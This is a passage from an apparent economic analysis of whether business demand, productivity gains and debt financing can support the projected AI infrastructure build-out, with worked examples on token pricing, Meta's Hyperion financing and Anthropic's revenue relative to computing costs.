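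Meta has gone further, cutting its number of Claude Code users from about 60,000 to 30,000, according to Kanchwala in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*. Both companies are moving staff to their own AI tools. Their employees will still use computing power, but the spending moves from BCG's $1.8 trillion for companies to its $204 billion for hyperscalers' own use. An insurer or a retailer can't do the same because it has no models of its own.

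Such companies can switch suppliers. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). He considers some open-source models just as good. Sacra describes how the coding company Cursor built one of its models on an open-weight Chinese one, which gives it more control over its costs. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Cursor's change probably lowered total AI spending, while Spellbook's left it roughly the same.

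So far the restraint is small compared with the growth. A third of $1 billion is about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much. But the risk is concentrated in a few large customers. The top five supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers that large have the most reason to build their own tools or to bargain.

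Companies also expect to spend more. According to a summary of a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, on the website stateofai.pages.dev, 86% of respondents expect their AI infrastructure budgets to grow over the next three years. The average budget is expected to triple, and large companies expect theirs to grow almost fourfold. Tripling in three years means growth of 44% a year, and quadrupling means 59%. Even if companies carry out these plans in full, their spending will grow more slowly than the 67% a year needed from BCG's starting point, though it would come close to meeting the rate needed from IDC's.

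### Falling prices and rising use

Spending is the number of tokens multiplied by the price of each. If the price halves every year, companies must double their use each year to keep spending the same. Suppose an insurer uses 100 billion tokens in 2026 at $5 per million and pays $500,000. By 2030 the price would be about 31 cents per million, and the insurer would have to use 1.6 trillion tokens to spend the same amount.

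| Yearly growth in tokens used | Tokens used in 2030, billions | Bill in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% more each year | 506 | $158,000 |
| Twice as many each year | 1,600 | $500,000 |
| Three times as many each year | 8,100 | $2.5 million |
| 3.3 times as many each year | 12,500 | $3.9 million |

The last row shows the insurer's share of BCG's requirement if its AI spending grows by 67% a year, like everybody else's. To spend that much, it would have to use 125 times as many tokens as in 2026. If it used five times as many, which most managers would consider a great success for AI, it would pay less than a third of its present bill.

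Anthropic's accounts suggest that the prices customers actually pay are falling much more slowly. Nolan reports that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have been $17.6 billion, so the average price fell by about 3.4% in the quarter, or 13% a year. A price that halves in a year falls by 16% a quarter. With prices falling by 13% a year, use would have to rise by a little over 90% a year for spending to grow by 67%. Anthropic's customers increased their use by about 52% in that quarter alone, measured at the old prices.

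*Anthropic IPO Preview*, an analysis from September, notes that Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for its Sonnet 5 model and kept the price at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, costs the same. But Anthropic's newer models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens, so at an unchanged price per token, customers pay about 30% more to process the same document.

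Customers can still lower the price they pay by choosing a smaller model. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5 and a fifth as much as Fable 5.1. A company that finds Sonnet good enough for routine claims can switch from Opus in an afternoon and halve the cost of that work, and the saving won't appear as a price reduction in Anthropic's accounts. Blake reports that many companies now make this choice for repetitive tasks such as resetting passwords and looking up personnel policies, for which a small specialised model can be as accurate as a large one.

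AI agents push in the opposite direction, because they use far more tokens per task than a chatbot does. An agent reads files, plans, calls other models and checks its own work, and the customer pays for every step. In one biology project that Sacra describes, about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, or about 220,000 each. A short exchange with a chatbot might use a few thousand. Gartner expects the computing cost of each agentic workflow to rise more than fivefold through 2028, even as tokens get cheaper. If that rise takes two years and the cost of a token halves each year, an average workflow would use at least twenty times as many tokens as it does now.

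This is the best reason to think that use could rise as fast as BCG's scenario requires, but it is also why buyers are setting limits. A company that runs 1,000 workflows a month at $2 each may accept its monthly bill rising from $2,000 to $10,000 if the agent now does work that used to take a person all day. If the agent just does more checking before it produces the same answer, the company will probably run fewer workflows or use a cheaper model. Gartner also predicts that through 2028 at least half of generative AI projects will exceed their budgets because of poor design and inexperience, so some of this overspending should disappear as companies learn.

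### BCG's advice on contracts

O'Niell's advice to Estrada to avoid long-term commitments to a fixed price per token is usually sensible for a buyer. If the insurer needed 100 billion tokens a year for three years, a contract fixed at today's price of $5 per million would cost $1.5 million. Paying the current price each year would cost $875,000 if prices halved annually, but $1.82 million if a shortage raised them by 20% a year, which is more than the fixed contract.

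The supplier, by contrast, is better off with the contract, because it can expect $1.5 million and plan its purchases of computing power. Without the contract, the supplier bears the whole risk of falling prices and may receive nothing after the first year if the insurer leaves. As more buyers follow BCG's advice, developers can count on less of the $1.8 trillion before they order computing power.

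Anthropic already sells mostly on these terms. According to Sacra, usage charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up 21%. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than it earned from July to September. Its own purchase and lease commitments for the following twelve months were $69.8 billion, about five times its contracted revenue. The analyst quoted by Morningstar fairly describes Anthropic's revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual, since customers keep returning without being obliged to.

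AI developers' customers have good reason to avoid long commitments, but developers can't easily avoid them with their own suppliers. Anthropic told investors that computing power bought under short-term commitments currently costs significantly more than power under its multi-year deals, and it attributes its third-quarter operating loss primarily to these short-term purchases. It therefore has good reason to make long commitments to its suppliers.

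Belt and Thomas expect futures markets for computing power to develop, in which buyers and sellers fix a price today for delivery later. A developer could then protect itself against falling prices without locking each customer into a contract. But someone else would have to take on that risk, and would want to be paid for it. A futures contract also fixes only the price, and doesn't oblige the insurer to use any tokens.

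### Money from wage budgets

Wages are the largest potential source of the $937 billion of new spending in BCG's scenario. American employers pay well over $10 trillion a year in wages, so the sum is smaller relative to wages than to technology budgets. If American companies supplied about half of it, in line with Oxford Economics' estimate of their share of AI spending, their portion would equal less than 5% of their wage bill.

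If companies kept half of what AI saved them, however, they would have to save nearly 10% of wages to pay for the same amount of AI. They could do this by cutting jobs or by hiring fewer people as they grow, and higher sales could replace some of the savings. Either way, the change would be large enough to show up in national employment figures.

IDC has compared AI spending with labour costs in the United States. It expects the ratio of AI investment to labour to rise from 19% in 2026 to 40% in 2029 in customer service, and from 14% to 32% in software development and IT operations. It expects the ratio to more than double in the other functions too. The levels are puzzling. Even the lowest ratio for 2026, 10%, would come to over $1 trillion if applied to all American wages, which is more than IDC's total for AI spending worldwide, so IDC must be using a narrower measure of labour. The ratios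 still indicate where IDC expects AI spending to grow fastest relative to staff, but they don't show that the money will come out of wages, because the ratio also rises when a company doubles its AI budget and keeps all its staff.

Forecasters rely on wage savings to different degrees. Bain & Company counted AI savings in its 2025 estimate, while Oxford Economics' forecast hardly depends on them. Its figures imply that companies' technology spending grows by no more than about 4.4% a year until 2035, and that AI spending reaches $3 trillion by taking a larger share of that total. BCG expects much of the growth in AI spending five years sooner, so its estimate depends more on money from outside technology budgets. Estrada's account of the scenario does not divide the $937 billion between wage savings, other savings and higher sales.

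Some companies may cut jobs to pay for AI before it has saved them anything. Anuj Kapur, chief executive of the software company CloudBees, told Axios that job cuts may be "the only lever they can pull" to offset their AI bills. AI suppliers receive the money whether or not their customers have saved any. But a company that dismisses people whose work AI can't yet do will have to hire replacements or accept worse service, leaving it less to spend on AI the following year.

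## Whether companies earn back what they spend on AI

In BCG's scenario, companies increase their AI budgets nearly eightfold by 2030, which they will do only if AI earns them more than it costs. Good experiments show that AI speeds up many kinds of work, but outside the technology sector there is still little evidence that this has raised profits.

### What executives report

The best-known evidence, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, is also some of the weakest. It covered 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% of them credited AI with at least some effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT). The share was about the same in 2025, although more organisations had since moved from trying AI out to using it widely. Only 6% said that AI accounted for at least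 5% of EBIT and had a significant impact, and that share hadn't changed either.

The 37% is a share of respondents, although McKinsey's commentary describes it as a share of organisations. The respondents include about 200 employees below management level, who may never see their employer's EBIT. The report doesn't include the exact question. The 37% counts a tiny effect the same as a large one, so the gains could have grown while the share stayed the same. The unchanged 6% suggests that they didn't grow much, but that group is only 92 people. Sampling error alone could hide a change of about three percentage points in the 37%.

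Even an executive who sees the accounts can't observe what the company would have earned without AI. People also misjudge what AI does for their own work. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), a running review of the research, describes an experiment by Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones the programmers could use AI tools for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. In McKinsey's survey, 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, and some of them are probably making the same mistake.

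Yotzov and colleagues got less encouraging results from a more representative survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69% of the businesses surveyed used AI. According to Imas, more than 80% had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years.

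Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 finance executives in the United States how much AI had changed their company's revenue and number of employees. The difference between the two changes is the growth in revenue per worker, which averaged 0.6% in 2025. The executives expected it to reach 1.8% in 2026. When asked directly about output per worker, they reported larger gains, and their answers for 2025 were close to the 1.8% implied for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue rises some time after productivity does. The executives may also be overrating AI, as METR's programmers did.

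Their forecast for 2026 deserves some caution too. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% of respondents to the 2026 survey said it had.

Baslandze and colleagues also found that the median large company expected to spend only $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median small one $357. If American companies supplied half of BCG's $1.8 trillion, they would have to spend more than $6,000 a year for every private-sector employee. On the same assumption, the average today is only about $850, which is above the median because a few companies spend heavily. Companies that invested in AI gained more than those that didn't, but the amount they invested made only a modest difference. A good return on a few hundred dollars per employee is therefore weak evidence that several thousand would also earn a good return.

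### Profit margins outside the technology sector

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, examines the profit margins of the S&P 493, which is the S&P 500 index of large American companies without the seven technology giants known as the Magnificent Seven. Rogelberg (2026), in *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype*, reports that the seven giants' margins rose from around 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while the others' stayed near 10%. Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, finds no better results in individual sectors. Health-care margins have halved since 2015, and those of consumer-staples makers are stuck near 6%. He concludes that the AI boom shows up only in the margins of companies that sell AI.

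Audited accounts are harder to inflate than survey answers, but AI budgets are still too small for this test to show much. Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion, a 10% margin and a technology budget of $500 million, and spends 5% of that budget, or $25 million, on AI. Even if AI brings in twice what it costs, the margin rises only to 10.25%, and an ordinary change in wages or energy prices could hide the difference. If AI took 25% of the budget, as in BCG's scenario for 2030, and still brought in twice its cost, the margin would rise to 11.25%. Slok's measure should therefore become a much better test as spending grows.

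Profit margins can also fail to reflect gains from higher sales. Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity gains were associated mainly with better products and reaching more customers, rather than with cutting costs. If AI raised the example company's revenue and costs by 2% each, its profit would grow by $20 million but its margin would stay at 10%.

Timing also affects the comparison, because companies deduct the cost of subscriptions and training from profit immediately, even if the benefit comes a year later. Margins also depend on much besides AI. *Still Waiting for AI to Trickle Down* (Slok, 2026) itself mentions that higher interest rates put pressure on financially weaker companies. Slok's data rule out a large, widespread rise in margins, but they can't show whether the return on AI is small or zero.

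### From faster tasks to higher profits

Controlled comparisons are the best evidence that AI itself causes a gain, and Imas summarises the main ones. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% to 15% more issues an hour, and less experienced agents gained 30% to 35%. Cui and colleagues (2025) analysed three randomised trials with nearly 5,000 programmers. Those with an AI tool completed 26% more pull requests (code changes submitted for approval), but a larger share of their attempts to build working software failed. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that AI support cut mammogram readings by 44%, while radiologists detected 29% more cancers.

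Few experiments measure AI's effect on sales or profits. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran seven in online retail, where a customer-service chatbot raised sales by 16% and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2%. Otis and colleagues (2023) gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser for five months. The adviser had no clear average effect on profits, because businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15% and weak ones did 8% to 10% worse.

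Much of the gain from speeding up one task can be lost before it adds to profit. In an example with invented numbers, a programmer costs $200,000 a year and spends 30% of the time writing code. AI doubles the speed of coding, which frees 15% of the programmer's time, worth $30,000. Checking the AI's code takes half of the freed time, and waiting for colleagues to approve the extra code takes half of the rest. The company gets $7,500 of additional work. After an AI bill of $5,000, it gains $2,500, or just over 1% of what the programmer costs.

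The losses are real. Imas points to meetings, code reviews and other steps that AI doesn't speed up, and The Decoder adds poor incentives and the work of checking AI's output. In a BCG survey of about 12,000 front-line employees, 42% said AI saved them eight hours a week. Rogelberg reports that most had little or no guidance on how to use the time, and half weren't using it for more strategic work.

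Rogelberg also describes how Ricoh, a digital services company, used AI to process insurance claims. Ricoh paid consultants $500,000 and AI fees of $200,000 a month, and at first the work cost three times as much as doing it by hand. Staff numbers fell only from 44 to 39. The fees came to $480,000 a year for each of those five jobs, so cutting them would not by itself justify the expense. But the division eventually tripled its productivity. If 39 people now do what would once have taken 117, the fees are about $31,000 a year for each of the 78 people Ricoh didn't need to hire. Whether the AI is worth that price depends on Ricoh having three times as many claims to process.

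Studies of whole companies find smaller effects than the best experiments. Imas reports that Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) studied more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024 and estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4%. They compared the firms with similar American ones to separate the effect of AI from the tendency of well-run firms to adopt it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not have lower wage bills than others, so any gains those employers made from AI did not come from spending less on staff.

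### Signs in the national statistics

Unlike profit margins, productivity statistics include most gains from AI even when companies pass them on to customers. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, calls the signs of higher American productivity "debatable and not large," though he believes a small increase has begun. In July he told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that AI may have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019.

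American output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s, according to the economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). But the acceleration began when AI spending was still small. Productivity has improved more in sectors that use more AI, though the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) also think the faster growth probably has causes older than generative AI, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) trace most of it to a few industries and find that AI adoption explains little of the change. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for working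 hours and how intensively companies use their resources.

A gain in output too small to see clearly in the statistics could still cover what companies now spend on AI. If American companies account for half of the $230 billion a year calculated from BCG's figures, they spend about $115 billion, or roughly 0.3% of GDP. Furman's guess of half a percentage point would be enough to cover that. By 2030, half of BCG's $1.8 trillion would be more than 2% of American GDP. Some of this money would be diverted from other technology spending that presumably paid for itself, but the new spending alone would exceed 1% of GDP. AI would have to raise output by at least that much to cover it, and a gain that large should be visible in the statistics.

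### Why the gains may come late

Many economists expect the gains from AI to be delayed because those from earlier technologies were. When factories first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the belts that drove the machines. Factories gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2026) draws on the historian Paul David, who dated this change to after 1914–17, more than thirty years after the first power stations. Similarly, in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom did not come until 1995.

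Syverson explains the delay with the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts AI pays people to redesign its work and train its staff. The result is valuable for years, as a new office building would be, but accountants record only the cost. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, like the letter J, when the company benefits from assets that don't appear in its accounts. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that for earlier technologies the first phase could last well over a decade.

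Some of the evidence fits this account. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the 6% with large gains had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. Aldasoro and colleagues found larger gains at European firms that spent more on training. Neither finding proves that the reorganisation or training caused the gain, because well-run companies may be better at everything. Furman told 冯 that most companies haven't yet used AI on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have gained a lot, and some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use it.

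Weak results today fit the J-curve as well as they fit the view that AI will disappoint. Syverson himself says that even persistently slow growth wouldn't prove that AI has no effect. The J-curve can be tested only when someone attaches a number and a date to it, as several forecasters have.

| Who expects it | Expected effect of AI | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Finance executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues | Revenue per worker up 1.8% | During 2026 |
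| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | Productivity up 1.4% | About the start of 2029 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Output up 1% | 2036 |
| Researchers at Anthropic | Productivity growth up 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points a year | As adoption spreads |

The last two forecasts come from a report by the bank BMO, which notes that Anthropic stands to gain from optimistic forecasts. If the Congressional Budget Office is right, AI won't raise output enough by 2030 to cover even the new spending in BCG's scenario. The executives' forecast of 1.4% would just about cover it, and Anthropic's would easily cover it if the faster growth began soon.

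Brynjolfsson thinks the later, rising part of the curve has already begun, according to *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026). Syverson, his co-author, thinks it is too early to know. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes Brynjolfsson's bet with the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity will grow by more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029. The outcome won't settle much about AI, because growth averaged about 2.2% in the first six years. Brynjolfsson can therefore win even if growth averages just above 1.2% in the remaining four, slower than in the 2010s.

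Even if the delayed-gains argument is correct, the gains may come too late for investors in today's data centres. A delay of more than a decade from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would last until the mid-2030s. BCG says the industry would need the money by 2030, and it assumes chips last five years, so those bought in 2026 would be worn out by 2031. Slok makes a similar point about share prices in a June note, *AI* (2026). He expects a painful fall if the gains take five years rather than five months, and thinks companies will slow their spending if they don't see a return quickly.

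AI could spread faster than electricity did, because most companies rent it and don't have to build anything first. They can start using a better model on the day it comes out. Reorganising work around it still takes time, and they may have to redo some of it when the next model can do more.

### What better agents change

Most of the research describes older AI. The Danish records end in 2024, METR's experiment used tools from early 2025, and the executives in the four-country survey were looking back over three years. Carollo and colleagues cite later measurements by METR showing that new models can complete longer and longer programming tasks. The tasks in METR's experiment averaged two hours, whereas the best agents can now often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The 19% slowdown is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of agents in late 2026.

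Better agents could also help companies turn more of the time they save into profit. Suppose that in the programmer example an agent tests and corrects its own code, so that the company can use three-quarters of the freed time instead of a quarter. The extra work is then worth $22,500. Even if the AI bill triples to $15,000, the company gains $7,500, three times as much as before.

So far there is little sign of this in company results. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents from large organisations who reported using agents on a large scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share reporting an effect on EBIT didn't change. Crawford Del Prete, a former president of IDC, said in late October that he could see early productivity gains, but not yet in the numbers (Vellante, 2026, *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?*).

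Surveys from the first half of 2026 probably understate what companies will earn from the agents they have now, because many companies had barely begun to use them and the agents have improved since. Nobody has yet measured how large the understatement is. If McKinsey asks the same question in mid-2027, the answers will cover the first full year with such capable agents, and another flat result would be hard to blame on older agents.

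### Who keeps the gains

A company can save a lot with AI and still end up no richer. Suppose a firm sells 10 million units a year at $20 each. It spends $10 million a year on AI, which cuts its other costs by $15 million. The table assumes it sells the same number of units throughout.

| Millions of dollars a year | No AI | Only this firm has AI | Rivals have it too, and prices fall by the net saving | Rivals have it too, and prices fall by the whole saving |
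|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 200 | 200 | 195 | 185 |
| AI bill | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Other costs | 180 | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| Profit | 20 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Gain to customers | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

While only one firm uses AI, it keeps the net saving of $5 million. Once its rivals have the same saving, one of them can cut its price to win customers, and the others have to follow. If prices fall by 50 cents a unit, customers receive the $5 million and the firm's profit returns to its original level. Prices can fall further if the AI bill is a fixed subscription. Each extra unit now costs $1.50 less to make, so a firm desperate for sales may cut its price by the full $1.50. Profit then falls to $10 million, at least until some firms give up and prices recover.

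If only this firm dropped AI, it would save $10 million, but its other costs would rise by $15 million, leaving it $5 million worse off. The two insurers in the example about the cost of falling behind also can't gain by dropping AI alone.

The example also shows a weakness in Slok's test. In the third case, AI saves the firm $15 million, but its margin rises only to 10.3%, from 10% before it bought any AI. One would therefore expect flat margins outside the technology sector if AI didn't work, but also if it worked well in competitive markets.

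Few markets are so competitive that customers receive all the gains, but Syverson notes that even monopolies normally cut prices when their costs fall. Employees may get a share too, since Aldasoro and colleagues found higher wages at European firms that adopted AI. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites research that found large gains to households from online shopping and fast internet. RAND notes that GDP largely leaves out the value of free services such as chatbots. These gains benefit the public, but data-centre owners can't collect them.

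A company that buys AI keeps more of the gains when its rivals can't easily copy what it has done. Anybody can rent the same model, but two years of reorganising work around it, or data that nobody else has, are harder to match. So the slow, expensive reorganisation that delays the gains from AI may also allow some companies to keep them.

AI suppliers can lose their share in the same way. If two suppliers compete for the firm's business and its AI bill falls from $10 million to $5 million, AI still saves $15 million in other costs. The supplier now receives a third of that instead of two-thirds, and the firm keeps the difference until its rivals get the same price and competition forces it to pass the saving on to customers. Slok warns in his June note that if the price of most AI use falls towards zero, there won't be enough revenue for all the hyperscalers, even if demand for computing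 power soars.

Investors now pay for part of what buyers receive. Fortune (2026) reports Slok's figure that companies selling models and applications have an operating margin of -59%, which means they spend $1.59 for every dollar they take in. To break even with the same costs and sales, they would have to charge 59% more. The firm's AI bill would rise from $10 million to $15.9 million, and an AI service that saves $15 million would no longer be worth buying. Developers may not need such an increase, because computing costs are falling and some of their spending goes on future models. Still, buyers' returns may be better today than they would be if buyers paid the full cost.

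Companies will keep buying at those prices only if AI is worth more to them than they pay. In the example, it saves $1.50 for every dollar spent. At that ratio, companies paying $1.8 trillion a year would need AI to save or earn them $2.7 trillion a year.

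## Whether the builders can finance the years before revenue arrives

Builders pay for a data centre years before customers' money covers the cost. Estrada reports that BCG considers the AI build-out more resilient than earlier infrastructure booms, partly because hyperscalers have paid for much of it from their own cash flow. If a data centre earns less than hoped, a company that used its own cash has made a poor investment, but one that borrowed the money may go bankrupt.

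O'Niell would watch for a lasting shift from cash to debt and for computing capacity that runs without earning enough revenue, both of which he would treat as warning signs. The shift to debt has begun. Revenue is harder to judge because few model developers publish full accounts, but Anthropic had to do so before it could sell shares to the public.

### From cash flow to debt

In his September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet raised their combined capital expenditure from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Their projected spending for 2026 exceeds $800 billion, which would be more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

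*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a January bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, anticipated this. It found that the companies' free cash flow, which is what remains of operating cash flow after capital expenditure, had fallen below capital expenditure. This means capital expenditure was taking more than half of operating cash flow, and on the projections for 2026 it takes all of it.

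BCG is right that the boom was at first financed mainly from cash flow, which has risen along with spending. J.P. Morgan Asset Management describes it the same way. Even if capital expenditure exceeds cash flow by 10% this year, the companies' own cash could cover nine-tenths of it. But they also use that cash for dividends and share buybacks, and the gap could widen quickly. If capital expenditure grew by 30% a year from $800 billion and cash flow by 20% from the same level, the five companies would need $200 billion from other sources in 2028.

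Microsoft's operating cash flow comfortably exceeded its capital expenditure in the June quarter. If that quarter was typical, the other four companies' combined capital expenditure is well above their combined operating cash flow.

Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Most of the bonds run for over five years, so the companies won't have to refinance them while they wait for revenue. But investors became more nervous, and the cost of insuring hyperscalers' bonds against default rose, especially for those with weaker credit ratings.

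To pay for data centres, Alphabet sold $32 billion of bonds within a week in early 2026, including one that falls due in 2126. The bonds would cover less than a fifth of the $175 billion to $185 billion in capital expenditure it planned for the year. *The Crossover*, by the newsletter writer scenarica, therefore goes too far in concluding that hyperscalers no longer fund their infrastructure from earnings.

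Private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers without a bank or a public bond sale, is also growing. Aldasoro and colleagues put private credit to AI-related companies at over $200 billion, almost 8% of all private credit, and thought it could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Chicago Booth gives a similar current estimate, and adds about $35 billion that specialist computing companies have borrowed against chips and other assets.

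Morgan Stanley expects much more. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites the bank's forecast that hyperscalers' computing needs will take $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 through 2028, with debt supplying about 40%, including $800 billion of private credit. If the forecast is right, the sustained shift towards debt that O'Niell describes will happen well before 2030.

Lenders don't seem to regard AI as unusually risky. Private credit funds charge AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues think this conflicts with AI companies' very high share prices, and suspect that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate future profits. Lenders and shareholders could both be right, though, because share prices include the chance of enormous success, while loan rates reflect only the chance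 of failure, since a lender earns no extra interest when a borrower does spectacularly well.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

Some of the debt doesn't appear in hyperscalers' accounts. Meta's Hyperion project, a campus of about two gigawatts, is the best-documented example. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft describes most of the arrangement:

1. Meta began as the sole owner. It then sold 80% to funds run by Blue Owl, a private-credit firm, for about $2.5 billion and kept 20%.
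2. The two set up a joint venture called Beignet, which borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 by selling bonds. Fortune (2025) reports that the asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them.
3. Beignet uses the money to build the campus, and Meta will be its only tenant. Meta has agreed to five successive leases of four years each, starting in 2029 and ending in 2049, when the bonds fall due.
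4. Meta's rent pays the interest and repays the bonds.

Lenders wanted twenty years of certain income and Meta wanted to be free to leave if its needs changed, so they agreed on a residual value guarantee. Meta can give up part or all of the campus at the end of any four-year lease, but if the property then sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. If the minimum were $20 billion and a buyer paid only $12 billion, Meta would owe the other $8 billion, and the bondholders would still get their money.

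The investment blogger findvalue23 reports in *Study* that Meta must also cover any construction costs beyond 105% of the budget. If the campus opens late, Meta still pays the full rent and gets it back gradually as credits.

| What goes wrong | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Construction runs up to 5% over budget | Beignet's owners, mainly Blue Owl's funds |
| Construction runs further over budget | Meta |
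| Meta leaves and the campus sells for less than the guaranteed minimum | Meta |
| The campus sells for more than the minimum but less than its owners hoped | Beignet's owners |
| Meta can't pay its rent or honour the guarantee | Beignet's owners, then the bondholders |

Disappointing demand for AI would therefore hurt Meta long before it hurt the lenders. The credit rating agency Standard & Poor's recognised this when it rated the bonds A+, only one notch below Meta's own debt, even though Beignet has borrowed about 90% of the project's value.

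Under American accounting rules, Meta doesn't have to record the later leases or the guarantee as debt, although it is certain to owe one or the other. But Beignet's bonds yield 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly, and the difference adds over $5 billion of interest that Meta will cover through its rent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the extra interest is worth paying because investors value Meta like a fast-growing software company and might stop doing so if it took on heavy debts. Meta is worth more than $1 trillion, so $5 billion is less than half a percent of its value.

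Careful investors can add these obligations back. Moody's, another rating agency, found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which did not appear on their balance sheets. Anyone who looks only at reported debt can therefore easily miss BCG's first warning sign.

The $30 billion almost certainly doesn't cover the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, buildings and power for two gigawatts cost about $26 billion, and the computing equipment would cost another $56 billion. He says hyperscalers mostly buy the equipment with their own money, while outside lenders finance the buildings. This makes sense for the lenders, because a building may still be useful in 2049, by which time a chip bought in 2029 will be obsolete.

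### Borrowing against chips

Model developers have started using similar arrangements for the chips themselves. Epoch AI describes how a company called AI XPV Platform borrows from investors, buys racks of TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can take the racks.

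The chip designer Broadcom supports $30 billion of this financing, which lowered the interest rate. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without its support, and they are more exposed than Hyperion's bondholders. Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying if demand for AI collapsed, which is also when the racks would be worth least. The short lease reduces the investors' risk, since they should have their money back by the time the chips wear out.

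Chip suppliers also share the risk when they support their customers. Chicago Booth cites a $6.3 billion agreement under which Nvidia will, through early 2032, buy computing capacity that the neocloud CoreWeave can't sell. The agreement makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow money for Nvidia's chips. But if demand falls short, Nvidia will lose chip sales while paying for unused capacity.

PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that large bond sales such as Hyperion's have eased an earlier fear that many data-centre loans would fall due at once. It still warns that chips could lose their value before their leases end. A five-year lease avoids that problem only if the chips last five years.

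### What Anthropic earns from its computing power

O'Niell's other warning sign is weak revenue from capacity already in use, and he expects the evidence to appear in AI developers' public accounts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis for Fortune, gives figures for the first half of 2026. Combined with the third-quarter results, they allow a comparison of revenue and computing costs over three quarters.

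| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, billions of dollars | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure costs, billions of dollars | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of those costs | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. That ratio has improved greatly since then, even after the setback in the third quarter. BCG's estimate requires $15 billion of revenue per gigawatt, about 1.5 times the yearly cost of owning and running that gigawatt, and Anthropic has recently exceeded that ratio.

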